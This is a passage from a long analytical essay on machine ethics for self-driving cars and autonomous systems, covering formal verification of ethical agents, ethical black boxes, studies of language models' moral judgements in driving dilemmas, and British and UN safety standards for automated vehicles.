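Some properties can also be hard constraints, which override all priorities. Drechsler and Plump's example is non-discrimination. Their code ranks an action that breaks a hard constraint below any action that doesn't, so the program would let someone die to avoid discriminating. They present the list only as an illustration, but it shows how easily a formal rule can have a consequence few people would accept.

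### What the proofs leave out

All these proofs concern the agent's choice given its beliefs. In workshop slides, Fisher says that by verifying an agent we learn "not what system does, but what it tries to do" and why.

The researchers did not verify the low-fuel example, but it illustrates the gap. Suppose they had proved that the agent always picks the best plan in that example too. If the aircraft's camera misses a motorcyclist, the agent believes the road is empty and lands on it, and the proof still holds. The proof also holds if the planner wrongly predicts that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach the road, or if a gust pushes the aircraft into the field where there are people. The checks on the intruder example took only seconds partly because the researchers treated such things as given.

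Learned components widen the gap. A car would probably use one neural network to detect people and another to predict where they will walk. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) explains that such components are much harder to inspect than explicit rules, although researchers are developing ways to verify them. One basic check is whether a network could classify two images differently when they look identical to a person, but a network that passes may still fail to recognise some pedestrians.

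The proofs also take the ranking as given. In one example from the aircraft paper, the brakes fail on the runway. The aircraft can turn left and risk hitting the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a person, or go straight on and risk hitting a manned aircraft. The text ranks damage to the aircraft itself as the least bad outcome and a collision with the manned aircraft as the worst, so the agent turns left. A printing error in the code listing reverses the ranks. An agent that ran this code would head straight for the manned aircraft, and a model checker could still prove that it always picks the best plan according to its ranking.

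Deciding whether the intended ranking is right is harder than correcting a misprint. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that values elicited from stakeholders cannot guarantee that a machine's ethics are correct. The aircraft team drew its scenarios from discussions with a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Both know about flying, but they have no special right to decide what risks the people under the flight path must bear. An explicit ranking at least lets those people see what they are objecting to, and a regulator could replace it without rewriting the agent.

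The aircraft agent assumes that it is in one context at a time. If two contexts overlap, there may be no single ranking of concerns. One context may rank concern A below B and the other may rank A below C, without either determining whether B or C is worse.

### The value of a partial guarantee

The usual reply is that engineers never expected one proof to cover a whole machine. Bremner and colleagues concentrate the proof on the decision-making because it is new, whereas the lower-level controls are also found in machines without autonomy and can be checked with well-understood methods. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* similarly argues that verifying a car's decision-making code is useful even without a model of the whole vehicle.

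This seems right as long as nobody claims that the proof shows the agent is safe. Tests only sample the choices an agent can make, while a proof can rule out a whole class of bad ones, including rare choices that may never come up in millions of miles of driving. A proof also helps investigators narrow down the cause of an accident. If a verified aircraft hits someone in a field when a better plan was available, the fault must lie in its beliefs, its ranking or its controls, assuming that the model matched the code.

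Testing can cover some of what the proof leaves out. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that researchers had found when testing a robot in the field. Luckcuck also recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and confining learned components to tasks such as vision, with an architecture that stops their errors from spreading.

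Run-time monitoring checks a proof's assumptions while the machine operates. A monitor for Bremner's robot could raise an alarm if the comparisons between tasks stopped being consistent, because the proof would then no longer apply. But a monitor detects only what its sensors can measure. The machine also needs a safe way to respond to the alarm, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop as a walking robot can.

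Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a project that used both formal proof and run-time monitors to check a robot arm meant to catch space debris. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and gripping in the right place. The monitors detected faults that the engineers introduced deliberately, and tests on a physical rig exposed limitations that had not appeared in simulation. Farrell and colleagues still conclude that how to assure autonomous systems remains unresolved. Explicit rules cannot always replace learned components, because learned systems generally cope better with large problems.

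### The ethical black box

Since no combination of these methods excludes every failure, investigators need evidence of why a machine acted as it did. Winfield and Jirotka proposed an ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores a robot's sensor data and the control processes that used them. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, explain why the reasons matter to regulators. A car may speed because its information about the limit is wrong, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The first car needs a better map or camera, while the second raises the question of whether its rules should allow speeding to avoid a crash.

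Bremner and colleagues built such a recorder into their NAO. About once a second, it stores everyone's location, the tasks under consideration and their scores, the agent's beliefs, the rule it applied and the task it selected. When the robot obeyed the order to approach the dangerous object, the log showed that the robot had the order among its beliefs and never compared the tasks for danger to itself, because obedience came first. An investigator could therefore rule out a failure to detect the danger.

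A similar log in a car would fill the gap in the German law on accident data. After a collision with a pedestrian, the log could show whether the car failed to detect her, wrongly predicted that she would stop, or detected the danger and gave priority to its passenger. Only the last is a failure of values, and so a reason to change the ethical rule.

The recorder has to keep the raw sensor data as well as the beliefs, because a pedestrian the car failed to detect would not appear among its beliefs. Outsiders also need access to the data. Bremner and colleagues note that companies with data recorders in their vehicles have so far let only their own experts use it, and argue that outside scrutiny matters more than fears about liability.

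The NAO's log is useful because the rules it records are the ones that produced the action. A neural network that made the ethical choice itself would leave a record of inputs, outputs and millions of intermediate numbers, but no rule that an investigator could read. Researchers mostly evaluate such systems by comparing their judgments with people's.

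## Language models and learned moral judgement in driving dilemmas

A large language model is a neural network that learned to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developer usually adjusted it afterwards using people's ratings of its answers. Unlike the aircraft agent, it has no written ranking of concerns. If it tends to favour children over old people, the tendency is spread across billions of numbers, and perhaps nobody decided on it. Researchers therefore check its values by giving it dilemmas and inferring its preferences from the answers, much as the Moral Machine did with people, but the inference covers only the kinds of dilemma they tried.

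### Distance from the human average

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto put the survey's dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most configurations judged 10,000 scenarios that varied the survey's nine factors. Those that used extended reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering, judged only the first 5,000 because they take longer.

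Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured their distance from the human ones:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's AMCE for a factor and h is the human one. Two factors are enough to show how this works. The human AMCE was 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for inaction, and the three models are invented:

| | Youth | Inaction | Distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
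| Humans | 0.49 | 0.06 | |
| Model 1 | 0.19 | 0.46 | √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.79 | 0.46 | √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | √(0.49² + 0.06²) = 0.49 |

Model 1 favours the young much less than people do, and model 2 favours them much more, yet both get the same score. Model 3 scores slightly better than either, although it may be choosing at random.

Larger models were closer to the human average. The distance fell in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation, and small models differed from one another much more than large ones did. Newer models did no better than older ones after Takemoto allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the result may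 not hold for the stronger models released since.

Extended reasoning helped small models most. The fitted figures imply that it reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, by 9% for one with 100 billion, and not at all for one with 1,000 billion. Takemoto suggests that reasoning may be necessary in safety-critical uses where computing power is limited. However, a car in an emergency also has little time, so it may be unable to use extended reasoning.

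A smaller distance is also not clearly an improvement. The target is the survey's average, which includes a preference for executives over homeless people. A model that ignores status moves further from that average, although most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore status. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure refers to this average and not to a universal moral standard, and that nobody has yet shown the practical value of a smaller distance.

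### Rewording the dilemma

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study by Takemoto with small changes to the wording. The original prompt labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and required a one-word answer. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference of Llama 2, a small model from Meta, reversed. The model had mostly been choosing by label, and with the new labels it nearly always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

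A model that always picks the same label should have average marginal component effects (AMCEs) near zero. Llama 2 did not, because the software that generated the scenarios was unbalanced. When a scenario set a larger group against a smaller one, "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore get an AMCE of 0.5 for saving more lives, regardless of what the scenarios described.

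Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four models. The largest, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6% of scenarios. None of the others did so in more than 1.3%. Rewording changed the largest model's answer 16% of the time on average when the two groups differed only in species, 22% when they differed only in number, and 70% when they differed only in gender. The inconsistency on gender is not necessarily a fault, since a model that gives gender no weight has to choose arbitrarily. But a car would be unacceptable if punctuation or labels changed its choice between killing more people and killing fewer in 22% of cases.

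These models are old, and larger ones may answer more consistently. But *Scaling Laws* relies on the earlier study's method, used the same prompts for every model and does not mention rebalancing the scenarios. If small models choose by an option's label and large ones by its content, part of the trend may come from better reading rather than from values closer to people's. Takemoto expects other prompts to change the numbers but not the direction. That is plausible, and rerunning the scenarios with the labels swapped would be an easy way to check.

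*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Morally irrelevant noise changed how many moral features eight models listed in a case, but had little effect on the content of the lists. But a model that lists the same considerations every time can still choose differently between them.

### A driving policy trained on two people's judgements

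In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make the choice itself, rather than questioning a finished model. The network takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

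A codebook defines the right utilitarian answer as the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. The right Kantian answer is always to stay on course, on the grounds that swerving into someone uses that person as a means. This is a crude reading of Kant, and it makes the Kantian half of the experiment trivial, because a network can get every answer right by choosing to stay on course regardless of the scenario.

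The training signal came mainly from two college students with no formal background in ethics. They compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each action a score r that predicted their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a student prefers A is 73%. The driving network then practised for two million steps to maximise a total reward:

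R = 0.3 · R_base + 0.7 · R_learned

R_base is a fixed term for basic safety, and R_learned is the score from the reward model.

The Kantian network learned to stay on course, which Mbrice and colleagues treat only as a sign that their software works. The utilitarian network agreed with the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the students' judgements and trained the network on a fixed reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the students rewarded self-sacrifice more than saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference accurately.

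Their evidence fits a fault in training at least as well as a preference for self-sacrifice or inaction. The network never swerved left, although that was the right answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored 50%. Neither preference gives an obvious reason to swerve right but never left. In their training curves, the learned reward levelled off while true performance kept falling, which they attribute to a reward model that had overfitted noise in the students' answers. They do not report how often the students chose self-sacrifice, which would help to decide between the two explanations. The comparison with 90.3% is also doubtful, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage.

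Mbrice and colleagues accept that their findings concern two raters and may not generalise. The 40 numbers match the format of the CARLA driving simulator, but the researchers did not run the simulator, and the network made only a single choice from each list. The students' lack of training may have made their intuitions more typical, but it did not give them the right to decide for pedestrians.

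### Searching for the tests that matter

When testers can examine only a machine's behaviour, their choice of scenarios matters a lot, because a fixed set may miss the situations where the machine behaves worst. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) choose tests one at a time, using each result to pick the next. The method treats the system as a black box, so it could apply to a learned driver as well as to a written rule.

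Their model has two layers, both Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict a value for an untried scenario and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The first layer predicts measurable outcomes of a scenario, such as cost or fire damage, and the second predicts how a stakeholder would judge those outcomes. Because nobody has ethical scores to train the second layer on, it learns from comparisons between two outcomes at a time. The program picks the next scenarios to test by adding up how much each test would reveal about the outcomes, how much it would reveal about the stakeholder's preferences, and how highly the stakeholder would probably rate the result.

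The case studies cover placing small energy sources on a power grid, deciding whether a drone should spray retardant on a fire, and choosing routes through city traffic. SEED-SET generated up to twice as many of the best test cases as rival methods and covered the space of possible scenarios 1.25 times as well. Its advantage was greatest in complicated settings. A single-layer model that predicted preferences directly from the scenario beat random sampling on a small grid but failed on a larger one, where 40 numbers describe each design.

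The search results depend on the stakeholder's instructions. In the drone study, the instructions favoured high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, so the search looked for bad outcomes. In the grid study, they favoured designs that served neglected areas at low cost, so it looked for good ones. Anyone using this method to find a car's ethical failures would first have to say what counts as a failure.

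In the main experiments, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, acted as the stakeholder by following written instructions. Parashar and colleagues measured success with a formula they wrote to approximate its preferences, and a separate ranking of its choices on the grid gave roughly the same results. The gains therefore show that the search efficiently finds what the instructions describe, but they are not evidence about what pedestrians would object to.

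The method also needs a complete list of relevant outcomes in advance. It might be good at finding traffic situations in which the Munich planner levels down, because risk to each person is measurable. But if the list leaves out how predictable the car is to a cyclist, the search will not target manoeuvres that startle her.

### Moral Turing tests

Even a well-chosen test needs a standard for the right answer. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral discourse from a person's. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which the machine passes if judges find its answers at least as moral as a person's.

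Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions of the test on GPT-4. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, is or is not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other came from the best answers of 68 philosophy students. Before participants knew this, they rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy than the students'. After they learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified the computer's passage more than half the time.

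GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were better, although many participants also mentioned word choice and length. The result provides little evidence about driving, because participants judged explanations of acts that most people already consider wrong or rude, and none of the passages involved a choice between two victims.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) compares a machine with ethicists instead of the public. Its program learns a written rule from cases on which ethicists agree. In one set of cases, a car can take control from its driver. Each action gets a score for each of five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver is speeding to a hospital, taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) and leaving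 her in control scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). Leaving her in control is right, so the program subtracts the first set of scores from the second and stores the result, (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), as an example. From six cases it produced a rule with five clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of them.

Five ethicists then answered 28 questions about driving, medicine and rescue, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. This overstates the program's performance, because 60% of the questions came from its training cases and one of the ethicists, who had worked on the project, agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%).

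Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that moral Turing tests are not enough to evaluate a machine's behaviour. They prefer verification, by which they mean designing a system to be transparent and to represent explicitly how its decisions follow from norms. Others, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*, still defend the test.

The rule that GenEth learned is good evidence for Arnold and Scheutz's argument. One clause favours the action that better keeps the car in its lane, and another favours the action that better prevents imminent harm. Suppose a driver leaves her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Steering back satisfies the first clause, even though the car would then hit the pedestrian. Leaving the driver in control satisfies the second, so the rule favours each action over the other. None of the eight driving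 questions contained this conflict, so the ethicists' agreement could not reveal it, but anyone can find it by reading the rule. In a language model, a tester would find the same flaw only by happening to try a case that exposed it. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the rule, and this one could be added easily.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that matched the average human answer would have shown only performance, even if that answer were always appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate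 the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further difficulties from the roadmap: many considerations interact in a moral judgement, including some that are morally irrelevant, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

The distinction matters for cars because traffic produces combinations of circumstances that no tester thought of. The researchers consider proof of competence probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to UAB, the university of one of them. Rewording experiments partly test competence. A competent model might change its answer when a pedestrian's signal turns from red to green, but not when the label "Case 1" becomes "(A)".

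The Moral Machine format is badly suited to testing for competence. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing tests for using prepackaged scenarios that highlight the moral features, for predicting verdicts instead of examining reasoning, and for neglecting whether a model recognises that it needs more information. All three criticisms apply here, because the prompt identifies who is elderly and who is crossing illegally, requires a one-word answer, and treats a refusal to choose as invalid. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise a similar concern in *Beyond Verdicts* about evaluations that focus on matching human judgements.

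Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when leading models write marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, they include 83% to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. It argues that earlier open-ended tests did not draw out everything the models could offer. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but a list of considerations does not show how much weight each should get.

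### From a verdict to a manoeuvre

A model's verdicts could be sensible and stable but still poorly predict what a car would do. Like the survey, the written dilemmas leave out the car's sensors and controls. None of the 75 configurations in *Scaling Laws* controlled a vehicle, so its results cannot show whether a model that chooses to save the larger group in a written dilemma would also steer a car away from that group.

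In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a language model drive in a highway simulator. They drew ten principles, such as benevolence and moderation, from 131 Confucian classics and attached them to 135 example situations. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, reviewed the principles and examples. At each step, the program retrieves the three examples most like the current traffic, and the model chooses whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on.

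The model completed 30 steps without a collision in 93%, 86% and 72% of runs as the traffic became more difficult, 8 to 25 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. But a car that crashes in 28% of runs in the hardest traffic is far from roadworthy. The success rate also measures only whether the car avoided collisions, so it does not indicate whether the car treated other drivers benevolently or just kept its distance.

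A more direct test would give a model each conflict twice, once as a written question and once as a situation in a simulator, and count how often the manoeuvre matched the answer. If the two often differed, a regulator should judge the car by its manoeuvres, because they can injure people.

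## Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver

Britain plans to judge driverless cars mainly by the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this standard applies equally to an ordinary left turn and to the last second before a crash. The Act has no rule for dilemmas, whereas German law restricts which factors a car's software may use in an unavoidable accident.

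The standard comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls it the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. A court applies it to one driver after the event and never has to define it completely, but a regulator has to apply it in advance to software that may drive thousands of cars.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose four-year review led to the Act, had consulted on three possible standards:

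- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

A car could meet one of these standards and fail another. If it brakes abruptly for every shadow, drivers who hit it from behind may be legally at fault, but no careful driver brakes like that. A fleet could also drive better than the average person, since that average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, and still drive worse than a careful one. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions therefore recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a standard, and Parliament later wrote the first of the three into the Act as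 a minimum.

### The self-driving test

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in case they need to intervene. The minister assesses this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways but not for central Leicester.

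The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The second definition is more sensible than requiring perfect obedience, which would leave Goodall's car waiting behind the fallen branch. But both definitions depend on what is acceptable, and the Act lets the Secretary of State decide that, with "particular regard" to a published statement of safety principles.

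Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister must frame those principles so that the cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without the cars. Meeting the first aim does not guarantee the second, because if cheap robotaxis draw people off trains and buses, there could be more collisions in total even though each car drives carefully.

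Another section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies the same standard to people who take over from the car. Someone who takes back control after the car makes a mistake remains protected from prosecution for the result, as long as she then drives as a careful and competent driver would.

### Ten draft principles

The department published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. Self-driving vehicles should:

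1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly vulnerable ones
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
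10. take account of the territory where they operate

Most of these principles describe good driving before anything has gone wrong. A careful driver passing a parked van slows down in case someone steps out, so a car that meets principle 3 should face fewer dilemmas. If a pedestrian steps out anyway, one careful driver might brake and another might swerve, and the principles include no rule for choosing between them. Drivers at a workshop in Leicester listed managing "moral decisions" among the things a driverless car would have to do, but none of the ten principles covers this.

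Principle 6 comes closest to a rule about distributing risk. A car should try to keep risk low for the people inside and outside it, without "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any one group. If danger arises anyway, the car should limit the potential harm. The draft does not specify how to weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's.

The word "disproportionate" weakens the protection. In the imaginary city where driverless cars cut total deaths by 30% but raised pedestrian deaths by 25%, a manufacturer could argue that the rise was proportionate. That argument conflicts with the consultation paper's own position that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The road-safety charity PACTS (2024) reports that the government's notes on the original Bill described a principle to ensure that the cars do not "adversely impact vulnerable road users". Deleting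 "disproportionate" would bring the draft into line with that position, the government's notes and the European experts' first recommendation.

The draft also contains no numerical target. Some people had suggested requiring the cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest few per cent of them. The department declined for three main reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon. A fair benchmark is hard to set, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. And collision figures become available only after the minister must decide whether to authorise the car.

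These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of authorisation, and Goodall's figure of 300 million miles supports the first. They are weaker reasons for having no target at all. The law firm CMS notes that section 38 of the Act requires the minister to report every year on how the fleet performs. Without a target set in advance, the minister who authorised the cars will also decide afterwards whether their record is good enough.

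The department left explainability and protection against hackers to other rules. Of the 61 people and organisations who answered a question about these omissions, 61% agreed with them and 26% disagreed. Some objectors argued that leaving out explainability could weaken ethical oversight of the cars' safety decisions. Having the requirement matters more than which document contains it, but the draft would not require a manufacturer to show, before its cars reach the road, that it could later explain why one of them protected its passenger instead of a cyclist.

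### Objections to a human benchmark

The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the standard in the summer of 2025. A common complaint in its summary of the replies, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), is that the careful and competent driver is too low a bar. Some respondents thought it suggested that the government accepts the current number of deaths. Others pointed out that the public holds railways and airlines to much stricter standards than motorists.

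The department responds that careful and competent drivers are better than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding more than international rules do would delay cars that could save lives. The objection about definitions also applies to the department's own standard, since the department concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the replies.

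The argument from delay is better, but it assumes that people will use cars that only just meet the standard. In a survey by the consultancy DG Cities (*Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*), 36.8% of respondents said they would use a driverless car that was as safe as a competent and careful driver. That rose to 56.5% if the car was slightly safer and to about three in four if it was much safer. Like the surveys of car buyers, this measures what people expect to do with a product few of them have tried. If their expectations are right, a lower standard could slow adoption too.

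A deeper objection is that machines fail differently from people. A careful driver who misjudges a junction once will probably get it right the next day, but a software fault may make a car misjudge it every time, along with every other car that runs the same software. Respondents also warned that a car may not detect when it has misunderstood a situation. A non-driver in Leicester thought the cars deserved the same leniency as people, since nobody bans all drivers after one accident. But a crash by one of these cars is stronger evidence about the others, because the whole fleet may have the same fault.

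Principle 9 covers part of this objection by requiring a car to recognise its own limits. Some industry respondents would drop the human comparison and rely on the manufacturer's own evidence of safety, but that would remove the one part of the standard that ordinary people can picture. It seems better to treat the careful driver as a minimum and add separate tests for faults that only machines have.

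People also object that "careful and competent" is vague. A driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". The department responds by defining the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving enough space. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to train as examiners. Programmers still have to convert "enough space", which examiners can judge by eye, into a specific distance.

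### A formula for a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formulas for careful driving that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns rules that most drivers would accept, such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is poor, into conditions that software can check. The best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

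d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. If d is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. During the response time, the car behind covers 7.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 metres and speeds up to 16.5 metres per second. It needs another 34.0 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 14.1. The safe gap is therefore 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 28 metres. This is close to the 30 metres given by the Highway Code's two-second rule at this speed.

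The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions about the car behind | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Responds in 0.5 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 28 m |
| Responds in 0.5 s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 11 m |
| Responds in 1.6 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 63 m |

According to respondents to the call for evidence, courts consider 1.6 seconds, the response time in the last row, reasonable for a human driver. By this formula, a person who keeps to the two-second rule is not safe in the worst case, although most people would call her careful. A machine that responds quickly and brakes hard could follow at 11 metres and always stop in time, but the driver in front would probably think it was tailgating her. The British standard therefore has to specify whether a car should match careful drivers in its behaviour or in its results. The draft assumes that careful behaviour will produce good results, which is usually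 true of people but less certain for a machine with different abilities.

Once somebody has fixed the numbers, a tester can easily verify the car's behaviour by recording the gap at every moment and comparing it with d. Fixing the numbers takes a value judgement as well as an engineering one, because longer gaps reduce the risk of a collision but let fewer cars through each junction. The assumed braking rate can also be wrong on a wet road. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, though it may still be in accidents that others cause. That aim is closer to the Law Commissions' second standard than to the one Parliament chose, and it provides no way to choose between two victims.

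### When the principles conflict

The draft does not rank its ten principles, although they can conflict. If a cyclist falls in front of a car, the car may have to cross a solid white line to avoid her. Principle 1 requires the car to obey the road markings, while principle 3 requires it to take appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm.

The public has given mixed answers. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the bus must always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents wanted it to minimise harm when it would otherwise injure someone in a collision. At the department's own workshops in Norfolk, the group of non-drivers listed both following the Highway Code with no deviation and obeying the law "unless avoiding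 an accident". They probably had ordinary driving in mind for the first and emergencies for the second, which would put avoiding an accident above following the Code.

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a way to write down such rankings. In their "rulebooks", each rule scores every possible manoeuvre by how badly the manoeuvre breaks it. The rulebook ranks some rules above others but need not rank every pair. Manoeuvre x is at least as good as manoeuvre y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, y breaks some higher-ranking rule more badly.

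For the fallen cyclist, suppose that avoiding harm ranks above both obeying road markings and driving smoothly, and that the last two have no ranking between them. With invented scores, the car has three options:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of injuring someone | Metres across the line | Braking beyond the comfortable limit (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently in lane | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line into an empty lane | 0 | 20 | 0 |
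| Brake hard in lane | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Braking gently ranks below both other options because it breaks the highest rule more severely. Crossing the line and braking hard can't be ranked against each other, since each breaks a rule that the other keeps and neither rule outranks the other. The verified aircraft agent gave every concern a numerical rank, so its designers had to compare every pair of concerns. A rulebook lets a legislature settle the conflicts it cares about and leave the rest to regulators or manufacturers, who can add rankings without reversing the legislature's.

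A rulebook that always puts avoiding harm first needs a threshold below which a risk is too small to count, as the aircraft's ranking does. Britain's statement of principles is a convenient place to set both the ranking and the threshold, because Parliament must approve it. One added sentence could rank avoiding serious injury above obeying road markings.

### The United Nations regulation

A car can drive well in an examination and still have faults that the examiner never sees. British officials will therefore also require each model to pass type approval, the technical approval of a vehicle design, before authorisation. They will use a new United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. A UN forum on vehicle rules voted for the regulation in June 2026 (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). It requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent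 and careful human driver, which is almost the same standard as in the British Act.

The regulation has four main requirements. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and fixing dangers from the first design until the last car is retired, and submit it to an audit. It must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulators are credible. It must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. And it must monitor and report how its cars perform in service, and fit each car with a recorder that stores safety data.

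A safety case might claim that the car can always stop for someone who steps out from behind the parked van. The argument would be that the car slows until it can stop within the distance it can see. The evidence would include brake tests on wet and dry roads, thousands of simulated pedestrians and records from trials. An assessor can challenge the claim, the argument or the evidence, for instance by asking whether the simulated pedestrians include running children.

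The rule about simulators addresses a problem with the Munich planner, which was tested in simulations that measured risk with the planner's own formulas. The main weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer chooses the claims and gathers the evidence. Critics who responded to the British call for evidence compared this unfavourably with the way governments license drivers and regulate medicines. In-service reports can expose a bad safety case, but only after the cars have been on public roads.

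The regulation voted on in June will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries that belong to the underlying treaty object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote. A companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), has the same four elements. The United States planned to publish that text for public comment, and China described national rules that build on it with more detailed provisions.

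### Who had a say

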